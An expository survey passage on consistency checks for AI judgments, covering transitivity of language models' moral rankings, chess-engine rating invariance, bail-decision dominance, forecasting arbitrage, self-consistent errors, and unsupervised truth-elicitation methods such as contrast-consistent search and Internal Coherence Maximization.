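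### Seven moral principles

Wasson and colleagues tested whether five models' moral verdicts were transitive. The models judged which of two acts was worse, where each act broke one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. For example, a model might have to compare a boy setting traps to kill stray cats with an ambassador joking abroad about the stupidity of Americans. The researchers used six groups of acts, from the most to the least serious, and presented all 21 pairs of principles in both orders for each group. This gave 12 sets of answers for each model and 60 in all.

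Because they worked with probabilities, they needed a definition of transitivity for a judge who doesn't always give the same answer. Economists and psychologists call such definitions stochastic transitivity, and several are in use. Wasson and colleagues applied three standards:

- **One ranking, loosely followed.** There is a ranking of the seven principles such that, in every pair, the model chooses the higher one at least half the time. Of the 60 sets, 36 met this standard.
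- **One ranking, firmly followed.** The same, but at least nine times out of ten. Only 8 sets met it.
- **A mixture of rankings.** The model acts as if it drew a complete ranking at random for each question, with some rankings more likely than others. Only 13 sets met it.

The mixture standard allows some majority circles. If a model answered each question from the ranking of one of the three company directors, picked at random, its majority choices would form the same circle as the board's votes. It would still pass as a mixture because each director's ranking is consistent. A model that always chose A over B and B over C, and tossed a coin between A and C, would loosely follow the ranking A, B, C but fail the standard. No mixture of rankings produces those answers, since every ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C.

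The models passed in 36 of 60 sets, far more than chance would produce. There are 2²¹ = 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 questions, and only 7! = 5,040 of them fit a ranking, so a model that answered at random would pass 0.24 percent of the time. Selten's measure, which subtracts this chance rate from the observed pass rate, is about 0.6. Many of the failures were slight: each set has 35 groups of three principles that could form a circle, and 15 of the 24 failed sets contained just one circle. GPT-5.2 passed in 10 of its 12 sets and DeepSeek V3.2 in 9, while Llama 4 passed in only 4.

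The models had to answer without reasoning first. Reasoning might improve their answers, given how much it helped the GPT-5.4 models with the ladders, though the result for GLM-4.5 suggests that we can't count on this.

### Reversing the order of the two acts

A ranking of moral principles shouldn't depend on which act is presented first. Wasson and colleagues compared the two presentation orders for each model and each group of acts, and in 26 of 30 comparisons the ranking or the circles changed. The changes varied widely in size. In one of DeepSeek's groups, only emotional care and fairness swapped places, in the middle of the ranking. In one of Grok's, physical care moved from first to second-to-last.

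The larger changes follow an odd pattern. In all five cases where Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 gave a complete ranking for a group in both presentation orders, one ranking is nearly the reverse of the other. Llama 4, for instance, ranked sanctity, physical care and liberty as the most serious in one order and the least serious in the other. This could happen if the models strongly tended to choose the act in a particular position and the pairs always listed the principles in the same sequence. It could also result from a mistake in matching the answers "1" and "2" to the acts after the order was reversed, in which case the three models would be much more consistent than they appear. Wasson and colleagues comment on two of the five cases and attribute them to presentation order. They have made the probabilities public, so others can check.

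The result for GPT-5.2 doesn't have this problem. Three of its six groups were identical in both orders, and the others differed only modestly. Even so, the right ranking shouldn't change at all with the order, and an examiner who asks each question in only one order would miss any change.

### Rankings that come from averaging

Researchers usually ask a question in both orders and average the answers to cancel out any bias toward one position. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles and tested the averages as a single set of answers. Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier study of human judgments. Gemini met the mixture standard on average, although none of its 12 individual sets had met it.

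An average can be transitive even when nothing that went into it is. Suppose a model answers three questions about acts A, B and C twice, in different contexts:

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Context 2 | 40% | 40% | 95% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 52.5% |

In context 1, the model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. In context 2, it reverses all three judgments. The averages rank A worst, then B, then C, a ranking the model gave in neither context. Averaging can create or remove a pass on the single-ranking standard. On the mixture-of-rankings standard, it can create a pass but never remove one, because if the answers in every context are mixtures of rankings, their average is too.

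Wasson and colleagues report that the averaged rankings did not match the ranking for any individual set of acts. In their tables, this is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the same as the one it gave for the fourth set, in both presentation orders.

The averaged ranking may also be weak evidence of a model's principles. People had rated how wrong each act was, and in all six groups they rated the act that broke physical care worse than the one that broke loyalty. A model that ranked the acts only by how bad they were would put physical care above loyalty every time, even if it had no view on which principle matters more.

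### Choices with only two things to compare

Transitivity seems much easier for models when the options are simple. Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments described only by their expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. In a test of dominance, every model favored the option with both a higher return and a lower risk in every pair. They also tested sets of three investments. When a model favored A over B and B over C, they checked whether it also favored A over C. Random answers would pass half the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 85.7 percent of the time, and the other eleven models passed between 95.7 and 100 percent of the time.

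So the circular preferences among moral principles probably don't come from a general inability to keep comparisons in order. Questions about return and risk give both as numbers, but questions about moral principles don't specify how to weigh loyalty against liberty. However, before testing for consistency, Buchanan and Foster averaged each answer with the answer to the same question in the reverse order, which can produce consistency where there was none.

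The correction was necessary because most of the models strongly favored one label even when both options were the same investment, and several did so almost every time. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the investor gets the same thing either way. But the same bias could decide a model's answer when it chooses between two moral verdicts that are close but not identical.

Another test measured whether adding a clearly worse third option changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Google's Gemma 4 did worst, scoring 0.122 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to the odds between the original two changing by a factor of about 15. A change that large would rarely alter the model's choice if the odds were a million to one, but often would if they were close to even. A judge who meant its verdicts to depend only on the two options would have to explain why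 the third made any difference.

Every model was averse to risk, but the strongest aversion was nearly four times the weakest. The axioms don't determine which degree of aversion is right. Buchanan and Foster showed this in practice by training one model, Llama 3.1 8B, toward two attitudes to risk, one almost neutral and one much more cautious. Its choices closely matched each target, so training could give the same model either set of values.

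### Keeping to one school of ethics

Nokhiz and colleagues checked for contradictions in longer answers. They combined four scenarios with three schools of ethics, wrote three wordings of each combination, and put them to three models, which gave 108 answers. For each scenario and school, they compared each model's three answers in pairs, which makes nine pairs across the models. Their highest contradiction rate was 78 percent, meaning they counted a contradiction in seven of the nine pairs.

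Those seven pairs are about a woman with dementia who asks every morning where her late husband is, and whose child tells her he is at the grocery store. One wording, written to suggest an ethics of duty, is an objection that the lie breaks a universal duty to tell the truth. Another is an objection that telling her the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Llama 3.1 leaned toward the lie after the wording against it and was more evenly balanced after the wording in its favor. The test is fair, because a model with settled views should resist this sort of pressure, but it measures how easily a model is swayed as much as whether its principles conflict.

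Their worked example suggests how translating answers into logic can create a contradiction. Llama wrote in one answer that whether the lie is right depends on motives and consequences, and in another that it depends on weighing honesty against harm and considering long-term effects. The researchers counted a conflict because the two conditions differ, though most people would call the answers vague and roughly compatible. At the other extreme, none of the nine pairs conflicted when the scenario, also worded in terms of duty, was about sharing a library budget between large and small branches. Across all the scenarios, the conflict rate was 25 percent for duty wordings and about 20 percent for utilitarian ones.

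### Whether a model works for what it prefers

If a model's choices fit one ranking, and that ranking represents values in the ordinary sense, the model should sometimes act on it, as a person who cares about a charity will work harder to raise money for it. Zhou and Ackerman tested this with essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. They told each model that it was in a competition and that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if its entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's fitted ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. Other language models then judged which of the two pieces was better, without knowing which outcome was tied to either.

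The judges preferred the piece written for the highly ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The preferred outcome did not clearly improve the writing in any of the 28 combinations of model and task.

The models could have written better, since adding a plea to try hard, with the outcome held fixed, led the judges to prefer the resulting piece 76.8 percent of the time, with a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" also helped, though less. When winning would fund something harmful, the quality fell below that of a prompt with no sponsor, and the judges chose the piece written for the harmful outcome only 40.5 percent of the time. So the models respond to what their work will fund, at least when their training has taught them to avoid it.

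Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes shouldn't count as evidence that the outcomes motivate a model. Their design leaves some room for doubt, because three of the four kinds of outcome were lives saved: people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. A model may prefer saving one group to saving another and still try equally hard for both, as most doctors would. A stronger test would compare an outcome the model likes with one it would rather prevent, although it is hard to find an outcome of the second kind that isn't harmful in the sense the model's training covers.

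Models' choices may also be more closely connected to some behaviors than to others. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Someone who uses a model as an adviser would therefore have more reason to worry about the ranking than someone who uses it as a translator.

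## Consistency checks on chess positions and bail decisions

With perfect play on both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, even if nobody knows which. There may be no such right answer when a language model ranks loyalty against liberty. Fluri and colleagues began with chess in 2023 because machines already played it better than people. Their method, which the World Cup forecasts illustrated, assumes that each question has a true answer, so if a model breaks a consistency rule, at least one of its answers must be wrong. They preferred rules that always hold, so that every breach would be a real error, and accepted that they would miss many errors as a result.

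### Turning the chessboard

They tested Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine that plays better than any human. Leela searches possible continuations and rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Four changes to a position should leave its rating the same:

- rotating or reflecting the board, if there are no pawns and nobody can castle
- swapping White's and Black's setups, along with whose turn it is
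- playing a move when it is the only legal one
- playing the move that Leela itself recommends

After the last two, the other player is to move, so only the sign of the rating should change. The table shows how often the ratings differed by more than a given amount.

| Change | Positions | By more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
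| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped setups | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68 percent and recommended a rook move. After that move, it estimated Black's chance at zero, because the move let White force checkmate.

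The rule about turning the board follows from the rules of chess. Only pawns and castling depend on which way the board faces, while the other pieces move the same way in every direction. In a position without pawns or castling rights, each legal move therefore has a counterpart in the turned position, and a checkmate in one is a checkmate in the other. If White can force a win from one position, White can force a win from the other by playing the matching moves. Even a weak player who has never seen the position can be certain that two very different ratings can't both be right.

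More search made Leela more consistent. When it looked at only one position before answering, its rating changed by more than 0.25 after 11.2 percent of its recommended moves. With 400 positions the figure was 0.2 percent, and with 3,200 it was 0.03 percent.

Stronger engines weren't always more consistent, though. Another engine, Stockfish, can rate positions with either a neural network or a formula that experts wrote. Given equal amounts of search, the version with the formula loses most games to the version with the network. It also did worse on two of the four checks, but it was no less consistent about recommended moves and swapped setups. An engine that rated every position 0 would pass all four checks perfectly, even though its ratings wouldn't show which side was winning.

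### Extra crimes that help the defendant

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, whether defendants should get bail. For each of 1,560 real defendants, they wrote ten variants of the record, five worse and five better, changing only the current charge, the number of earlier crimes or the number of juvenile charges. The rule was that a worse record must never improve a defendant's chance of bail.

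The model broke this rule for 78 defendants, or 5 percent. Ten of these cases were reversals between yes and no, and the other 68 involved an "undecided" answer. With more randomness in the model's answers, the number of violations fell to 21.

The bail rule is a form of dominance in which the respects compared are the charge and the counts of earlier offenses. It doesn't follow from fixed rules, as the chess checks do. Earlier studies with the same kind of prompt had asked whether the defendant would commit another crime. Fluri and colleagues changed the question because they thought that, beyond some point, one more crime might conceivably make a person less likely to reoffend. But they considered it "definitely unfair and illogical" to release someone because he had committed more crimes.

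It is probably unfair to favor the defendant with the longer record, but that is a judgment about justice. Someone who thinks bail should depend only on the risk of a new crime can accept the rule that a longer record should never help a defendant only if she also accepts that a worse record never lowers that risk, which is the claim the researchers wanted to avoid. If extra crimes sometimes did lower the risk, she would think it right to release the defendant with the longer record. So a breach of the rule shows that at least one decision is wrong only if we agree that a longer record can never count in a defendant's favor. Most people would agree, and GPT-3.5-turbo's reversals are much more likely to come from careless reasoning than from an unusual theory of bail.

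A judge who denied bail to everybody would never break the rule. Fluri and colleagues suspect that the model did fairly well because each case consisted of a few facts, which made it easy to apply a simple policy consistently, good or bad.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

How much we learn from a pass depends on how often wrong answers pass too. Suppose we are 60 percent confident that a model's answers to a set of related questions are right, and that right answers always pass the check. If wrong answers pass with probability f, Bayes' rule gives our confidence after a pass as

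0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4f).

If wrong answers pass 90 percent of the time, our confidence rises only to 62.5 percent. If they pass 20 percent of the time, it rises to 88 percent.

An examiner rarely knows f, the share of wrong cases that pass, but can use the overall pass rate instead. The denominator is the share of all cases that pass, so confidence after a pass is confidence before it divided by the pass rate. In the bail test, 95 percent of defendants produced no breach. If we had thought that the model handled 60 percent of defendants correctly, a pass should have raised our confidence that it handled a given defendant correctly to about 63 percent. On those numbers, 40 percent of the cases were wrong and only 5 percent failed, so seven in eight wrong cases passed.

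Adding checks helps if the errors they catch are unrelated. If wrong answers had a 90 percent chance of passing each of ten independent checks, they would pass all ten only 35 percent of the time, and a pass would raise our confidence that the answers are right from 60 to 81 percent. But the checks may all miss the same mistake. In the test of seven moral principles, random answers fit a single ranking 0.24 percent of the time, while answers based on an exactly upside-down ranking always do. Suppose we think there is a 60 percent chance that a model has the right ranking, a 20 percent chance that it answers at random and a 20 percent chance that its ranking is upside down. After a pass, random answers are almost ruled out, but the chance that the ranking is upside down rises to 25 percent, and more tests of transitivity won't lower it.

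Passing a consistency check is also stronger evidence if the search for failures was thorough. Fluri and colleagues used a program that repeatedly altered chess positions to make Leela's ratings disagree, and it found up to nine times as many of the worst failures as random sampling did. They saw something similar in a small model that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. Rewording a random fact in the case seldom changed the prediction, but rewording the fact with the most influence on the model's output changed half of its "no violation" predictions, although the meaning stayed the same.

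### Witnesses who agree

Philosophers have studied a similar question about witnesses because of coherentism, the theory that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, many modern coherentists claim that a good fit is a sign of truth, though coherentists today usually don't think that truth consists in fitting together.

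A crime has ten equally likely suspects. Each witness names the culprit 30 percent of the time, and otherwise names one of the other nine at random. If one witness names Dan, the chance that he did it is 30 percent. If two witnesses name him independently, it is 62 percent, and if three do, it is 86 percent. Each witness is usually wrong, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

The effect disappears if the witnesses know nothing and each names a suspect at random. Dan's chance of being guilty then stays at 10 percent however many of them accuse him. It also disappears if the second witness just repeats the first, which leaves the chance at 30 percent. If the second witness copies half the time, two accusations raise it to only 34 percent.

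Most philosophers who work on this now accept that agreement supports truth only when each source has some credibility of its own and the sources are at least partly independent. Roche argues in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that the need for individual credibility is compatible with coherentism. Coherentists deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, but they can still allow that a source has some credibility by itself. Luc Bovens, Stephan Hartmann and Erik Olsson found that even when the sources are credible and independent, no measure of how well reports fit together can guarantee that the better-fitting set is more likely to be true, other things being equal.

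One language model's answers to many questions seem more like repeated interviews with one witness than statements from many witnesses. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions, then sampled 15 more answers to each question with some randomness. They called a model's main answer a self-consistent error if it was wrong and all 15 extra answers matched it. In two families of models, the larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones.

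They also tried a common way of finding errors, which treats an answer as suspicious if the model's attempts disagree. They scored it by how often it rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where guessing would score 0.5. The low score is partly built into the design, since they selected these errors for being repeated, but it does mean that asking again can't reveal them.

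Comparing a model's answers with a different model's is a better check than asking the same model again. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. The advantage may be smaller on moral questions. Four of the five models in the test of moral principles ranked physical care first and loyalty last, but they all learned from much of the same human writing, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four people who had thought about it separately.

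More self-consistent models may even make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten leading models produce something with a given property and then check whether it had that property. For example, a model would rewrite a multiple-choice question so that the right answer was "none of the above", and then try to answer it. The study also tested the models on medical cases in which doctors had confirmed that AI systems make particular mistakes. The models that agreed with themselves more often repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Ten models are too few to settle much, and repeating known mistakes isn't the same as being less accurate overall, but the result is a reason not to choose a medical model for its consistency.

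### Forecasts that a trader could exploit

We can test whether more consistent forecasters are more accurate, because we eventually learn what happened. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a forecaster gives probability p to an event and q to its not happening. The trader can replace either forecast, and changing p to r earns log(r/p) if the event happens and log((1−r)/(1−p)) if it doesn't.

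Now let the trader change p to r and q to 1−r, so that the two add up to 1.

- If the event happens, the trader earns log(r/p) + log(r/(1−q)).
- If it doesn't, the trader earns log((1−r)/(1−p)) + log((1−r)/q).

Choosing r so that these amounts are equal gives the largest profit the trader can be sure of:

−2 log(√(p(1−q)) + √((1−p)q)).

The trader's guaranteed profit is zero when p and q add up to 1, and positive otherwise. If the forecasts are 50 and 60 percent, the trader moves them to about 45 and 55 and is sure to earn about 0.01. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent also miss 100 by ten points, but they earn the trader almost six times as much, because the same gap matters more when a forecaster is nearly certain.

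Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models on ten rules of this sort, such as the rule that an event can't be more likely than something it implies. They counted a rule as broken when the sure profit reached 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, broke the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1 in 58 percent of pairs built from prediction-market questions.

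They then compared inconsistency with accuracy, using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. Models that could be traded against for larger profits also tended to have worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.62 on questions from prediction markets and 0.49 on questions based on news articles. The most informative rule was that the chance of P times the chance of Q given P should equal the chance of both, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.71. For the rule about negations the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the models that broke it more tended to be somewhat better forecasters.

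Stronger models may be better at both consistency and forecasting. The models' error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38, slightly less than overall inconsistency did. Paleka and colleagues also left out any forecaster that did worse than always answering 50 percent, a strategy they note passes three of the ten rules.

### Whether consistent forecasts are more accurate

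If inconsistency caused bad forecasts, removing it should improve them. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini several related questions, works out the trader's corrections and reports the corrected forecast. The corrected forecasts were more consistent on the rules they corrected for, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

Training a model for accuracy seems to make it somewhat more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. On the same ten rules, training reduced the trader's profit by 15 percent overall. The model got much better at the rules about combined events and implications, but worse at giving an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 1.

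Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, improved both accuracy and consistency. For each question, they had a model write related ones: its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series in which each event implies the next. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each of these separately. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and GPT-5.1's reasoning, and revised the forecasts. Its training rewarded accuracy, consistency and staying close to the original forecasts. On 1,587 questions published after both models' release, the revisions lowered the Brier score by 9.3 percent, from 0.152 to 0.138.

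The comparisons in the table show where the improvement came from. The last column covers probabilities that should add up to 1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% |
| Without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% |
| Without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest change that removes all violations | −2.8% | −100% |
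| GPT-5.1 told to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

Dropping the reward for consistency left accuracy about the same, since the difference between 9.3 and 9.7 percent could easily be due to chance. Dropping the reasoning removed most of the gain in accuracy and hardly affected consistency. The methods that made the forecasts perfectly consistent did little for accuracy or made it worse. So the gain in accuracy came mostly from the evidence behind each forecast, and a model can use that evidence well without any reward for consistency.

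An example from Yuan and colleagues helps explain why the smallest correction that makes forecasts consistent improves them only slightly. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40 percent chance of winning by at least one point and a 50 percent chance of winning by at least five, which is impossible. The smallest correction sets both to 45 percent. If the true chances are 50 and 40 percent, both forecasts improve. If they are 40 and 30 percent, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it worse.

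Even then, the total squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.025. As long as the true probabilities obey the rules, moving to the nearest forecasts that also obey them never increases the total squared distance from the truth. But the gain can be small when the forecasts were only slightly inconsistent, and part of it may be on questions that the examiner made up for the check, so an accuracy score for the original questions alone may show no gain or even a loss.

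Moral verdicts lack even this modest guarantee, because we can't average "worse" and "better". Suppose the AI that ranks three military targets in a circle gets just one of its three verdicts wrong. Reversing any one verdict makes the ranking consistent, but if we pick one at random, we correct the mistake only one time in three. Otherwise, we end up with two wrong verdicts instead of one.

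## Truth labels chosen for consistency alone

The checks on chess ratings, bail decisions and forecasts compare answers that a model has already given. Researchers have also tried to use consistency to find the right answers. A language model may contain better information than its output shows, because a model trained to imitate people repeats their misconceptions, and a model trained on human ratings can make mistakes that the raters don't notice. If true answers are consistent with each other in a way that other answers aren't, a search for consistent answers might find the truth without anyone labeling answers as true or false.

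### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search, an influential method of this kind. It uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text, rather than what the model writes.

Burns and colleagues start with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and turn each into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". They record the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word, so they subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from the activations of each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". They then train a probe, a small formula that turns a statement's activations into a number between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the statement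 is true.

If the probe gives p to the "Yes" statement and q to the "No" statement, its loss on that question is

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

Training minimizes the average loss. The first part of the loss is zero when p and q add up to 1, so on its own it would allow the probe to give every statement 0.5. The second part is zero when p or q is 0, so on its own it would allow the probe to label both statements false. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25. The loss is zero only when one output is 1 and the other is 0.

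This formula doesn't use the right answers. It also doesn't determine which group of questions has the answer "yes", because swapping the two statements' numbers on every question leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues reported whichever of the two assignments was more accurate.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias toward one label. Probes trained on the correct answers reached 83.7 percent. When prompts began with wrongly answered questions, one model's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's didn't fall. Burns and colleagues argued that the method works because few other features of a language model are likely to be as consistent as truth.

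### A perfect score for any answers

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that consistency of this kind doesn't single out truth. The questions can be sorted into two groups in any way, for example by whether they contain the letter k. If h is 1 for questions with a k and 0 for the rest, and the probe gives p = h and q = 1 − h, then p and q always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. A thousand questions have 2^1000 possible labellings, and every one achieves the best possible loss. The utility function that Rohin Shah, a co-author, gave the twitching robot was also built from the behavior it had to fit. Since wrong labellings score as well as the right one, a perfect score by itself shouldn't raise our confidence in the labels at all.

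Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a result for imperfect probes. Given any probe and any labelling, we can replace p and q by 1 − p and 1 − q wherever the probe's answer differs from the labelling. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first part of the loss stays at 0.01. The second part falls from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula gives a lower loss for numbers close to 0 and not for numbers close to 1. Farquhar and colleagues correct this asymmetry, which makes the second part 0.01 in both cases. With the corrected loss, any probe can be changed to match any labelling without changing its loss.

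The theorems show that such probes exist, but training might not find them. The probe in contrast-consistent search is little more than a weighted sum of activations, which may be unable to sort questions by the letter k. The method could still work if truth were the easiest thing for such a probe to pick up, which we can find out only by experiment.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues used contrast-consistent search on Chinchilla, a large language model from Google DeepMind, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The method did well on ordinary reviews. They then added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. Accuracy at this task fell to 50 percent, no better than guessing, and many of the probes, which differed only in the random numbers from which training began, sorted the texts perfectly by the added word.

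In a more realistic version, each text included a sentence giving Alice's opinion of the review, again chosen at random as positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe may only have detected whether two words in the text matched, without representing anyone's beliefs. Even so, it failed to detect the review's sentiment.

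In another experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion of the text. The task was to choose a text's topic, and the examples in the prompt showed that Alice disliked capitalism and gave wrong answers whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the probes then gave the wrong answers about companies but did well on other topics.

A probe trained on the correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews. Farquhar and colleagues compared contrast-consistent search with a method that ignores consistency and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. The two methods agreed far more often than chance would explain. Both seem to pick up whatever difference between the texts is most prominent in the model's activations.

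Adding more consistency rules may not help much. A model predicts internet text better if it represents what different political groups, religions and cultures believe. Each group's beliefs, as the model represents them, would largely obey the same rules as the truth, so a probe that satisfied every rule could still be tracking one group's beliefs.

### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, add a second ingredient to consistency. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, uses a base model, also called a pretrained model, and searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score of a set of labels is

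U = α × (sum of log P(label | its example and all the other labelled examples)) − (number of inconsistencies).

Wen and colleagues call the sum of the labels' log probabilities mutual predictability. If the model gives each of four labels a 90 percent chance, given the other three, the sum is 4 × log 0.9, or about −0.42. If it gives each a 50 percent chance, the sum is about −2.77. The consistency rules are simple. For example, two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, and if reply A is better than reply B, then B isn't better than A.

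One of their examples concerns values. A model has to label four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a software test.

There are 16 ways to label them. The consistency rule requires opposite labels for 1 and 2, and for 3 and 4, which leaves four. Two of these favor honesty in one pair and dishonesty in the other, so their labels don't predict each other well. Of the remaining two, one favors honesty in both pairs and the other favors dishonesty in both. The choice between these two depends on the model's understanding of the word "harmless", not on consistency.

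The search begins with a few randomly labeled examples, typically eight. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and repairs any inconsistency this causes. It keeps the new label if the total score rises. To avoid getting stuck early, it sometimes keeps a label that lowers the score, but it does this less often as the search goes on. Wen and colleagues then train the model on the resulting labels.

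The table compares this with training on other labels. The numbers show how often each version was right on new examples.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on the model's own labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a solution to a math problem is correct | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Whether an answer is true or a common misconception | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
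| Which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5% | 79.7% | not tested |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

The model's own labels worked almost as well as the reference labels on the first three tasks, where the reference labels were the correct answers, and better on the replies, where each reference label was one person's opinion. Wen and colleagues were skeptical at first, so they removed the correct labels from their files and reran the search, and one of them reproduced the result with separate code.

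### What the consistency rule contributes

Five people also judged which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. Their answers were perfectly consistent, but the labels were right only 60 percent of the time on the test examples and 53.8 percent on the examples meant for training, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The form of the question guaranteed consistency, because a person who picks one post from each pair can't also pick the other.

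The consistency rule contributes little to the score. Wen and colleagues usually set α, the weight on the model's confidence, to 50, so raising its confidence in one label from 50 to 90 percent adds about 29 points, while an inconsistent pair subtracts at most 2. They found that only maximizing the score left many inconsistencies, so the search repairs them separately.

Without the consistency rule, the best results were often about as good, but the search more often gave every example the same label. This almost always happened with the pairs of replies and rarely with the common misconceptions. Identical labels are easy to predict, because a model that has just seen a hundred "true" labels gives a high probability to another. The rule blocks this useless solution, since "A is better" and "B is better" can't both be true. Beyond that, the labels depend mostly on mutual predictability, which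 depends on what the model learned before the search began.

Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method was bound to fail. They imagined someone who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and made pairs in which exactly one poem did. Labels that always favor the sun poem satisfy the consistency rule perfectly. But the model had only been told to judge which poem was better, and nothing it had learned about good poems favored mentions of the sun. The method did no better than guessing.

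### When another feature is more salient than truth

Someone who doesn't know the right answers to a set of questions can't easily tell whether truth is their most salient feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when it isn't. The paper compared several methods, including contrast-consistent search and a procedure that produces labels about as accurate as those of Internal Coherence Maximization with less compute. The comparison also included methods that learn from correct labels on an easy task, such as saying which of two numbers is larger.

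In one test, the model had to choose which of two solutions to a math problem was correct. Canavan and colleagues added a line saying that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, picked at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding extra exclamation marks and question marks to one of the solutions lowered accuracy by less than five points for most methods, and changing the tense lowered it by less than two. The professor's opinion was probably the most salient of the three features. Labels that always follow the professor are as consistent as the correct ones, because the professor agrees with exactly one solution in each pair.

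A second test used political statements from a fact-checking website, each labelled for accuracy and for whether it leaned left or right. The two labels were unrelated. Every method mostly sorted the statements by political leaning when the prompt asked whether a statement leaned left, and nearly all the methods still did so when it asked whether the statement was factually correct.

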